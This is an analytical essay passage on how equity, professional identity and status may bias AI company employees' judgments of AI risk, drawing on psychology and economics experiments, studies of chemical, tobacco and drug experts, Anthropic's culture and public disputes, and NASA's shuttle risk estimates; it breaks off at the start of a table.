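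An employee with shares in an AI company might therefore react too strongly to an alarming test result, rather than too weakly. That probably depends on how clear the result is. The news in these experiments was clear, so people had little room to dispute it. But Kunda's participants could find fault with a study's methods, and an engineer can do the same with a worrying but ambiguous result. Owning shares could then make her both pay close attention to the result and want to explain it away, and none of the experiments described here shows which effect would be stronger. The effect on attention also suggests that employees' opinions of their company will swing with its share price more than they should.

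### Escalating commitment

Bad news about a decision also reflects on the person who made it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organizational psychologist Barry Staw had business students act as an executive investing development money in one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen it. All then learned how it had performed and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division around $9 million.

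Staw's explanation was self-justification. Cutting the money would have meant admitting a mistake, so the students persuaded themselves that the division needed more. The experiment gave them no financial reason to do this.

Later research supports the finding better than the explanation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the studies on escalation and found that people responsible for a failing decision do tend to put more into it. But people who choose a division also tend to like it, while many of those who inherit the choice would have chosen differently. *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) took these preferences into account and found that they explained the effect of responsibility. People who inherited a decision they agreed with escalated much as if they had made it. So even in a randomized experiment,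 a selection effect can be mistaken for an effect of responsibility. The same mistake is possible with AI companies, where the people who approved a risky project are also the people who thought best of it beforehand.

Cognitive dissonance theory, which underlies Staw's explanation, has also been called into question. It holds that people who freely act against their beliefs feel discomfort and change the beliefs to fit. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in dozens of laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved toward the essay's position. Under the theory, those who felt free to refuse should have moved further than those who did not, but they didn't. Arguing for a position does seem to shift people toward it, but it is less certain than textbooks long suggested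 that they shift because they need to justify themselves.

### How denial spreads through a group

All these experiments tested people alone or in pairs, but a company can have thousands. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton University, modeled denial in larger groups in *Groupthink* (2013). Everyone in the model receives the same news about a shared project, so nobody can mistake a colleague's optimism for inside knowledge. They may still all deny bad news, because each person's denial changes what the others would have to face.

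The project is either good or bad, and each member decides whether to work on it, at a cost of c. A member's eventual payoff is

θ × [α e + (1 − α) E]

where θ is the value of the project, written θH if it is good and θL if it is bad. Her own effort e is 1 if she works and 0 if she does not, and E is the share of the others who work. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far her payoff depends on her own work, and 1 − α how far it depends on theirs.

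Members also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. A member enjoys or suffers s times the payoff she expects, so a higher s makes both feelings stronger. When bad news comes, she can accept it and stop working on the project, or she can suppress it by explaining it away or avoiding reminders of it. Suppressing it lowers her well-being by m, but she then believes with confidence r that the project is good, and keeps working.

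Without discounting of the future, which the full model includes, her net gain from suppressing bad news is

s r [θH − θL + (1 − α) λ θL] − [c − (1 + s) α θL] − m

where λ is the share of the others who accept the news. The expression that starts with s r is the improvement in her hopes. Against it stand the work she wastes on a bad project, the harm or benefit that this work brings her, and the effort of suppression. If anticipation means nothing to her, s is zero, her hopes have no value, and she never gains by denying a loss.

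Her colleagues' behavior enters only through λ, which multiplies θL. If θL is negative, work on a bad project does damage, and her gain from denial grows as fewer colleagues accept the truth, because accepting it would mean knowing that the project is harmful and that everyone around her is still working on it. If θL is positive, colleagues who work on a disappointing project still do her some good, so their denial makes the truth easier for her to accept, and denial is self-limiting. Denial is therefore contagious when it harms other people, which Bénabou calls the "mutually assured delusion" principle.

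Suppose a good project is worth $10 million to a member and a bad one −$10 million. A fifth of her payoff depends on her own work (α = 0.2). Working costs her $1 million, and suppressing bad news costs her $4 million. She also feels, in advance, half of whatever payoff she expects (s = 0.5). She then receives bad news about the project. If she suppresses it, she fully believes that the project is good (r = 1).

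| Her choice | If all her colleagues accept the truth | If all her colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the truth | 0 | −8 (damage) − 4 (dread) = −12 |
| Deny it | −2 (damage) + 5 (hope) − 1 (work) − 4 (suppression) = −2 | −10 (damage) + 5 (hope) − 1 (work) − 4 (suppression) = −10 |

She does what her colleagues do, because going against them would leave her 2 worse off. She accepts the truth if they all accept it and denies it if they all deny it, even though her information is the same in both cases. Her choice switches when half of them are in denial. A group of such people can therefore settle into either universal realism or universal denial, and denial leaves each of them 10 worse off.

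This can work even when she is aware of it. If she knows that she always turns bad news into good news, she will trust her optimism less and fall back on the odds she would have given before any news arrived. In the example, if everyone else denies the news, she is still better off denying it too, as long as she would have put the chance of a good project above 80 percent.

Leaders matter more than other colleagues in this model because their decisions affect other people's payoffs more. In Bénabou's analysis, both realism and delusion spread from leaders to the people below them, and members of an organization have mixed feelings about dissent, which can save them from disaster but also spoils the hopes of everyone who hears it. Equity strengthens the link between colleagues because it ties an engineer's wealth to thousands of decisions that other people make. The link would be weaker if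 she could sell her shares and escape the damage, since accepting the truth while her colleagues denied it would then do her little harm. But a lock-up can stop her from selling, and selling shares would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

Bénabou proved that collective denial can happen among people who otherwise reason well, but did not establish how often it happens. Silence inside a company also has other explanations, such as fear of losing one's job. Bénabou's account differs from these in predicting that members of a deluded group will act on their delusion with their own money, as some managers in mortgage finance did when they bought homes during the housing bubble. Managers who were only professing optimism for strategic reasons would have had little reason to make such purchases.

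### From students to experts with fortunes

Professionals show similar biases, though the evidence is thinner and the effects are sometimes smaller. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The auditors approved the company's accounts in 29 percent of cases when they worked for the company and in 21 percent when they worked for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. These auditors had reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

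Lawyers forecasting their own cases have real stakes and years of practice. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) reports on a national sample of US lawyers who estimated their chances of reaching a goal they had set for a pending case. They were overconfident on the whole, and those with more experience did no better. Some first had to think of reasons why they might fail, much as the business students had listed the weaknesses in their case, but this did not improve their forecasts. The exercise may help students who have had a role for an hour but not lawyers who have worked on a case for a year. However, these lawyers were not assigned their sides at random, and lawyers are more likely to take claims they think are strong.

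Some evidence also comes from negotiations with large sums at stake. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Negotiators on both sides named the districts they considered comparable to their own. Unions tended to name higher-paying districts than boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic and that some third factor may have caused both the different lists and the strikes.

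In the laboratory, $3 coincided with a bias of a few million dollars in a fictitious valuation, but we can't multiply that result to estimate the effect of $44 million in shares. Moore and colleagues did not find that more money meant more bias, so a founder with 450 times an employee's holding may be no more biased than the employee. Larger sums could also make people more careful. An AI researcher might risk prosecution, a ruined reputation and a fatal accident, none of which the students faced.

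Moore and colleagues doubt that such risks cancel the bias. Pressures toward the convenient answer, such as a manager's disappointment, tend to be immediate and certain, while penalties for error are distant and may never come. This argument is stronger for AI than for auditing, because auditors' mistakes often come to light when a company collapses, but someone who underestimates a small chance of catastrophe will usually never find out. Expertise may not help either, since experts can find better reasons for whatever conclusion they want, although they also have colleagues who can spot a bad reason.

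Spamann's students had held their side for only 40 minutes, whereas an AI employee may have held hers for five years. She has also seen internal evidence that may justify some of her optimism. In the experiments, both sides read the same file, so the results cannot show how much of a real disagreement comes from bias.

The experiments do at least suggest how large the bias can be. In the Texas case, plaintiffs expected an award almost twice as large as defendants did. A bias of that size could explain why an employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and a critic puts it at 10. It is too small to explain why someone else says 0.1 percent, unless years of commitment bias judgment far more than an afternoon's experiment does.

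## What do status and professional identity add to money?

A professor who owns no AI shares can still find it hard to conclude that AI is too dangerous to build if her reputation comes from building it. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, even advisers paid a fixed fee made judgments that favored their clients. Status and self-image are also harder to remove than a financial interest, because nobody can put them in a blind trust, and they rarely appear on disclosure forms.

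### Credit for being first

Scientists earn standing largely by discovering things before anyone else. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1957 that scientists, including those who cared little for money, have fought for centuries over who discovered something first. Whoever finishes second gets little credit, even if she worked independently and was only a week late. A researcher who holds back a result for safety testing therefore risks losing most of the credit for it, whether or not she owns shares.

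The pleasure of solving a problem pushes in the same direction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, described it in 1954 at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edited transcript, records him saying on the second day, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after they have succeeded.

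Oppenheimer used the same word for the hydrogen bomb. He had advised against a crash program to build one in 1949, but physicists found a much better design in 1951, and he said at the hearing that it was too sweet technically to argue with. The new design made the weapon no less destructive, so the appeal of the technical problem seems to have displaced his moral objection. But the design also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb more likely, which was a good reason to reconsider. Oppenheimer was also defending himself before a board that wondered whether he had opposed the bomb out of disloyalty, so he had a motive to make his change of mind sound natural.

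Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked why he worked on a dangerous technology. He had stopped by 2023, according to a New York Times interview quoted in McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton told the newspaper that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not (also reported in Fortune, 2023).

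That excuse fits poorly with how science gives credit. If a rival would have made the same discovery a year later, the discoverer only brought its benefits and harms forward by a year, yet she still receives all the prestige. A scientist can therefore take full credit for a discovery and almost no responsibility for its consequences, and both attitudes will seem reasonable to her.

### Self-image as an asset

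The economist Roland Bénabou, who modeled how denial spreads through a group, has also modeled identity with Jean Tirole. Their paper *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) treats people's beliefs about themselves as an asset that they invest in and protect. In the model, people don't fully know their own values and tend to forget why they made past choices, so they infer what they care about from what they have done. A woman who has spent years on AI safety would take those years as evidence that the work matters to her, so resigning would change what she could believe about herself as well as her circumstances.

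In a much simplified version, her satisfaction from her identity is

s × v × A

where A is how much she has built up, such as years of work, v is how valuable she believes it to be, and s is how strongly the thought of it affects her well-being. Suppose that s is 1 and that quitting would lower v from 0.8 to 0.3. A newcomer with two years behind her would lose 1 unit of satisfaction by quitting, and a veteran with 20 years would lose 10. If both have doubts about the work that are worth 5 units, the newcomer will leave and the veteran will stay. Staying adds another year to A, which makes the next doubt more expensive. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as escalating commitment, and it can continue even when each further investment leaves the person no happier.

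Becker's side bets, such as a mortgage that depends on her salary, also make it hard for an engineer to leave, but she can still know that her project is dangerous. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she protects her belief that the work is valuable, and this both makes it hard to leave and distorts her judgment.

The model also explains why some questions become taboo. Considering a price for something suggests that it has one, so people who think of a value as priceless avoid the calculation. For the same reason, an employee who is proud of her company's safety mission might never work out what level of risk would make her resign. Threats to an identity can also have opposite effects. People who doubt their values but haven't abandoned them have the most reason to reaffirm their identity, because those who are certain have nothing to prove and those who have lost faith have little to protect.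 Outside criticism could therefore make a wavering employee work harder for her company, but strong enough criticism could make her give up.

### Insiders and outsiders

Organizations can create such identities deliberately. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) opens with the example of the US military academy at West Point, which cuts new cadets' hair, puts them in uniform and drills them in the correct form of address on their first day. The army wants officers who will feel bad if they fall short of an officer's ideals, because nobody can supervise or reward their effort in battle.

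Akerlof and Kranton wrote a worker's satisfaction as

U = ln y − e + I − t |e* − e|

where y is her income and e her effort. I is what she gains from belonging to her category, e* is the effort of that category's ideal member, and t measures how much it hurts her to depart from the ideal. An insider identifies with the firm, and her ideal is high effort. An outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible.

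The effect on pay can be large. Suppose high effort counts as 1, low effort as 0, and t is 0.5. Suppose too that the firm can observe effort and pay for it directly, although in the full model it sees only its revenue. If low effort earns $100,000, a worker with no identity at stake will want at least $272,000 for high effort, an insider at least $165,000, and an outsider at least $448,000.

Akerlof and Kranton's account implies that firms should invest most in identity where results are uncertain and effort is hard to observe. Safety testing is such a case, because a manager can't easily tell whether an evaluator who found no dangerous behavior searched hard or barely searched. A tester who would be ashamed of a careless test is therefore more valuable than one with a bonus. Identity protects the public if the ideal employee is someone who finds faults, but if the ideal is to beat competitors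 to a release, employees will be ashamed of causing a delay. Akerlof and Kranton add that people can lose satisfaction when their associates fall short of the ideal and may retaliate, which gives a dissenter's colleagues a reason to make her life unpleasant.

A firm may still use high pay to motivate employees who identify with it. If these employees find hard work less of a burden, the firm may gain by offering them larger rewards to work even harder. A company can therefore have both a sincere sense of mission and very high pay, so outsiders cannot infer from either one that the other is unimportant.

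### Bank employees and coin tosses

At most companies, money and identity push people toward the same conclusions, which makes it hard to measure the effect of identity alone. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment that kept the money constant and changed which identity people had in mind. The 128 participants worked for a large international bank and had an average of 11.5 years of banking experience. About half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their jobs, and the rest answered questions about other things, such as how much television they watched.

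Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, alone, and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win about $20 on each toss. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid out only if a person's reported total was at least as high as that of a randomly drawn participant in an earlier trial. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but an honest group should report winning about 50 percent of the tosses.

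The employees who had not thought about work reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had thought about work reported winning 58.2 percent. If nobody cheated to their own disadvantage, the second group reported about 16 percent of its losing tosses as wins, and roughly a quarter of its members cheated.

Michel Maréchal says in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts people who already are. Bank employees were randomly assigned to be reminded of their work or not, so selection cannot explain the difference between the groups. Reminding 133 people in other industries of their jobs had no significant effect, and neither did asking 222 students about banking, so thoughts of money alone probably did not cause the cheating. Bank employees reminded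 of their work agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, and those who agreed more also reported more wins.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test in two other regions and found no significant effect.

| Bank employees | Wins reported, not reminded of work | Wins reported, reminded of work |
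|---|---|---|
| Original bank (128 people) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Asia Pacific (620 people) | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle East (148 people) | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The banks in the new study may have been more honest to begin with. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to volunteer (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). The bank they had studied had been through several prominent legal disputes. The new study's prizes were also smaller, at about $14 a toss. A word puzzle meant to confirm that the questions had made people think of banking failed in the Middle East, where many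 people wrote "cooker" instead of "broker".

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The published averages and spreads imply that the reminder's effect was plausibly between 0 and 13 percentage points in the original bank, and between −1 and 4 in the two new banks combined. Both results could reflect either a small effect everywhere or a large effect in one troubled bank and none elsewhere. Neither result supports a general claim that a professional identity corrupts people, and the original paper did not make that claim.

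These experiments also tested whether participants honestly reported coin flips they could see. They are much more relevant to what an AI employee would tell a regulator about a clear test failure than to what she would come to believe about an ambiguous one. When the Asia Pacific bankers' winnings went to a charity, the number of wins they reported was not significantly different. This matters for people who plan to donate their shares, because the good cause did not make the bankers noticeably more honest.

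### The responsible builder

Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The company has therefore defined itself by comparison with other AI builders from the start. A former employee quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* said that many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so think it responsible for the company to acquire more power.

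This reasoning can be sound, because if somebody is going to build very dangerous AI anyway, it is better for a careful company to be in front. Whether it applies to a particular company depends on how much that company's progress speeds up its rivals and whether it is more careful than they are. Employees will find it hard to judge how careful their company is by comparison, because they know its good intentions but mostly see only the conduct of the others. If all the staff of four equally large companies believe that their own company is the most careful, at least three quarters of them are wrong.

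Seeing themselves as careful builders can distort two of the staff's estimates in opposite directions. A careful builder is needed only if AI is dangerous, so they have a reason to overrate the danger of AI in general. They also have a reason to underrate the danger that their own company adds. Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if a competitor leads and 10 percent if her company does. Her job is justified by the ten-point difference, so her self-image is most likely to affect her judgment of that difference. Alarming public statements by AI employees are therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased about their own work.

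Many safety advocates reject the comparison that makes Anthropic look good. Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included people who want faster AI progress as well as people who want it slower. One complaint was that in February 2026 the company had dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

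Someone can criticize Anthropic without thinking that its staff are pretending. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that its leaders "aren't faking it". The safety commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in the same article, agreed that the employees are sincere, but argued that a company that worries about AI and builds it anyway makes building it seem acceptable for anybody. If Shapira is right, the company's good reputation is part of the harm, and its employees have a strong incentive not to notice this.

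People's values also control their conduct less than they expect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell message quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, Sharma described repeatedly seeing how hard it is to let values govern actions, both personally and across the organization.

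Status can also encourage caution. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Breaking such a public promise would embarrass him, so he has staked some of his reputation on restraint. But the promise binds him only loosely, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

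### Hiring for a mission

Akerlof and Kranton would expect people who identify with a company to turn down better pay elsewhere, and some of Anthropic's staff seem to have done so. Amodei said that when Meta was offering AI researchers enormous sums in 2025, several employees would not talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which "cannot be bought". TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* cites figures showing that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

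Loyalty to the mission cannot fully explain this. Employees who turned down Meta's money also kept their Anthropic equity, and they could have hoped, though not known, that its value would rise as much as it did. Google DeepMind, which has no comparable founding story, kept nearly as many people.

Anthropic's interview question about the stock falling to zero, which Axios first reported in August 2026, is meant to distinguish candidates motivated by the mission from those motivated by money. If it works, it reduces money's influence on risk judgments, since an engineer who would accept worthless shares has less reason to explain away a bad test result. But hiring for mission also selects for agreement. The company's values statement, quoted by Fore, praises the mission for letting people "act swiftly together" without competing goals pulling them apart. That unity helps a team ship software,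 but selecting for it excludes the people most likely to notice a shared mistake when assessing risk.

Hiring and departures can leave a company where most people agree, even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose half the applicants think that building frontier AI carefully makes the world safer, and the other half doubt it but would take the job. Interviewers accept 40 percent of the believers and 10 percent of the doubters, so believers make up 80 percent of new staff. If 5 percent of the believers and 20 percent of the doubters then leave each year, believers make up 87 percent of that group after three years. A new engineer may take their agreement as evidence that the belief is true, although it mostly reflects whom the company hired and who stayed.

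Some former Anthropic employees also found it hard to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk when talking with colleagues, according to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist whose article NDTV republished in November 2026. She warned of groupthink among the founders, whom the company describes in its stock market filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". She doesn't say how many former employees felt this way or give an example of anyone suffering for dissent. People who leave are also more likely than those who stay to have found the culture stifling.

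When Nolan asked about Anthropic's culture more generally, a spokesperson said the company wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. The statement does not address the claim that disagreement is difficult. Nolan's sources had nearly the opposite worry, that the safety culture had weakened as the company grew beyond a small group of like-minded researchers. The two worries could both be accurate if the early staff still shape the company's attitude to existential risk while many newer employees care less about it.

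Olson describes the prevailing view at Anthropic as the belief that a catastrophe may be approaching and that the company has a special role in preventing it. Pressure to agree about the catastrophe would raise employees' estimates of risk, while pressure to agree about the company's role would make them trust it too much. Interviewers could reduce this excess trust by asking candidates whether they would accept a financial loss for safety, without also looking for faith in the company's strategy.

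### Three pioneers with the same prize

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their contributions to AI. All three owe their standing to neural networks, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is, so pride in a life's work evidently does not determine a person's opinion of its risks.

Hinton resigned as a vice president and engineering fellow at Google in 2023, aged 75. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that he said the company had acted responsibly. By his own account, the job had limited what he could comfortably say but had not kept him from becoming worried. The New York Times wrote that part of him regretted his earlier work, but Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for The New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios'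 *Geoffrey Hinton* that he did not regret it.

His case counts against the idea that people always defend what they have built, though he was unusually free to speak because he was past normal retirement age and his reputation was secure. Warning that neural networks may become too powerful also implies that he was right to believe in them when hardly anyone else did. He could stop believing his work was harmless and still believe it was important. His warnings have since become a source of status themselves. The New Yorker's *ARE WE DOOMED* (2024) called him "a public authority on A.I. threats", a role he would lose if he announced that the threats had been exaggerated.

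LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He has long argued that language models, the technology behind chatbots, lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence requires. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company pursuing a different approach. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

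LeCun made the same argument against language models after he left Meta as he had while Meta was spending heavily on them, so his salary and loyalty to Meta are poor explanations for his calm about AI risk. But he still has money and pride at stake. He needs to be right about language models for his new company to look like a good investment and for many years of his public statements to look correct. His departure is therefore some evidence about the influence of one employer, but very little about the influence of money or pride in general.

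Bengio went from advancing AI to working on its risks. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* reports that he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safe AI, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts. Changing direction that late in his career suggests that he followed the evidence as he saw it. But now that he leads two efforts devoted to AI risk, it is easier for him to keep his current view than to give it up.

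### Alarm and doubt as careers

Bénabou and Tirole's model applies as much to people who warn about AI as to those who build it. A safety researcher who gave up a better-paid career because she expected a catastrophe would have to conclude that her sacrifice was for nothing if she stopped expecting one. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book on superintelligence made the subject prominent, spoke of the "long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention". When other researchers became interested in nearer problems such as privacy and unemployment, he feared that these would displace concern for the longer term. He may be right about the priorities, but one would also expect this fear from someone whose standing depends on the long-term problem.

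In 2015, a professional norm favored skepticism about rapid AI progress. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told a magazine that "nobody responsible" would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. That meant researchers' forecasts could affect their professional standing, so a young researcher who privately expected faster progress had a reason to keep quiet. Chatbots that could converse and write computer programs arrived well within the ten years.

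Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted in an interview that it would take at least 20 more years of research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced that its network could caption photographs. Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations between objects and language, without understanding. But he conceded, "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing, in which case I am wrong," and asked how anyone could decide.

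People alarmed about AI have had similar opportunities to explain results away. Bostrom expected intelligent machines to pursue their final goals rigidly, and The New Yorker reported that no one had a coherent way to make a machine respect the nuances of social cues. Language models later learned to handle many such cues just by training on human text. Someone who still expects disaster can reply that the argument was always about far more capable machines, and that a chatbot's handling of social cues is little evidence about its goals. This may be correct, just as Poggio may have been correct about understanding. But in both cases the person whose standing was at risk decided, after seeing the result, that it did not count. A forecaster who says beforehand which result would change her mind gives up that freedom, and risks more of her standing by ignoring the result than by admitting a mistake.

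## How have experts with a stake judged the risks of other technologies?

Nobody can yet check who is right about the dangers of AI, but some older disputes about risk have been settled. Secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, US house prices crashed, and NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights. People with a stake judged each risk beforehand, and their judgments can be compared with the outcome or with the views of experts who had less to gain.

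### Toxicologists and animal tests

Toxicologists judge which chemicals harm people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues surveyed toxicologists in the United States, Canada and Britain between 1988 and 1994. Among 170 US toxicologists, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called this an affiliation bias, meaning a systematic difference in expert judgment that goes with the expert's type of employer, whatever the cause.

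In general, the industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on humans, but they were less confident when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found a similar pattern among 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*).

| Statement | Academics who agreed | Government | Industry |
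|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Canada) | 71.7% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans (Canada) | 58.3% | 56.4% | 42.1% |
| The same statement about cancer (US) | 48.9% | 52.7% | 22% |

When the question was about cancer, agreement in Canada fell by 13 points among academics, 12 among government toxicologists and 26 among those in industry. Some fall is reasonable, because animals in cancer tests receive far higher doses than people normally do. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) found in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* that 86 percent of toxicologists in Britain thought such tests overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. The Canadian toxicologists in industry may therefore have given a widely accepted objection more weight than those in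 academia and government did. Kunda's research on uneven standards of proof would predict this, since the objection helps a chemical company only when a test finds cancer.

Selection could produce the same pattern, because someone who thinks most chemicals are safe will be more comfortable working for a company that makes them. The groups also differed in experience. In Canada, the academics did more research on animals, while those in industry did more product testing and worked more with humans. Slovic and colleagues warned that they could not separate the effect of an employer from these differences. Their groups were also small (37 to 60 people each), so the Canadian gap of 16 points between academics and industry could be due to chance. The US gap of 27 points is harder to attribute to chance. Strategic speech is the least likely explanation, because one answer to a questionnaire was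 unlikely to change a regulation.

The evidence left plenty of room for bias of any kind. The Canadian toxicologists also read a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, and only eight of them agreed with an official US panel on all four. Women were more likely than men to see signs of cancer in the data, so employer is not the only factor besides the evidence that is correlated with technical judgments.

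A recent survey suggests that the divide has lasted. The University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour but industry workers more reluctant* (2025) reports the views of 166 scientists in 27 countries on tests of how chemicals change the behavior of animals and people. Thirty percent of those in industry thought regulators should consider such tests, compared with 80 percent of academics and 91 percent of government scientists. Alex Ford, who led the study, suspects that companies fear higher costs and unwelcome findings. But academics have a stake too, since they do most of this testing and their work would gain importance if regulators used it. Government scientists are a more useful comparison because they neither sell chemicals nor do most of the studies, and they sided with the academics.

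### Tobacco and drug research

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero puts the difference at about 90 times. This is a ratio of odds (29 to 2 against 10 to 65) rather than percentages, adjusted for other differences between the articles.

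The quality of a review's methods did not predict its conclusion, so a reader could not have used it to tell which articles to distrust. The review's topic, its publication year and whether it was peer reviewed did not predict its conclusion either.

In most industries, outsiders can only guess whether companies believe what they say about risks. But lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which suggest that the companies made claims about secondhand smoke for strategic reasons. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London describe a Philip Morris proposal to organize teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Industry lawyers helped choose which research to fund. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found evidence that the smoke rising from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale, and the company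 kept the findings unpublished. Executives who believed secondhand smoke was harmless would have had less reason to hide such results.

The scientists who wrote the reviews may have been more sincere than the companies that paid them. A company that wants a skeptical review can look for a scientist who is already skeptical, but it can also influence what the scientist writes. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris executives commissioned a review from an author who had originally concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. They persuaded him to write that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the funding but not how far the company had shaped the article. Readers can't tell from the published text whether he had changed his mind.

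Bero also had a stake, since the American Cancer Society and a California tobacco research program funded her work. Her funding has little bearing on the documents' value as evidence, because the companies wrote them.

Drug research shows a much smaller gap. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covered 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 percent of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76 percent of sponsored ones would.

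The sponsored studies did about as well as the other studies on most standard safeguards against bias, and more often kept participants or researchers from knowing who was receiving which treatment. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favorable results in ways that the usual checks miss. A company can, for example, compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. But it may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would improve its results without any bias. Because sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, the review cannot show how much of the gap each of these practices explains.

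One of its findings does suggest that sponsorship affects how researchers interpret their results. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. A good trial limits what researchers can report as the result, but they have more freedom when they write the summary, and either wishful thinking or marketing could influence what they say there. Selection of what to test and publish probably explains most of the gap in results, and influence or strategic speech the rest. Concern about financial ties is also why drug regulators restrict who may sit on their advisory committees.

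### Managers and engineers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

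He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a mission.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
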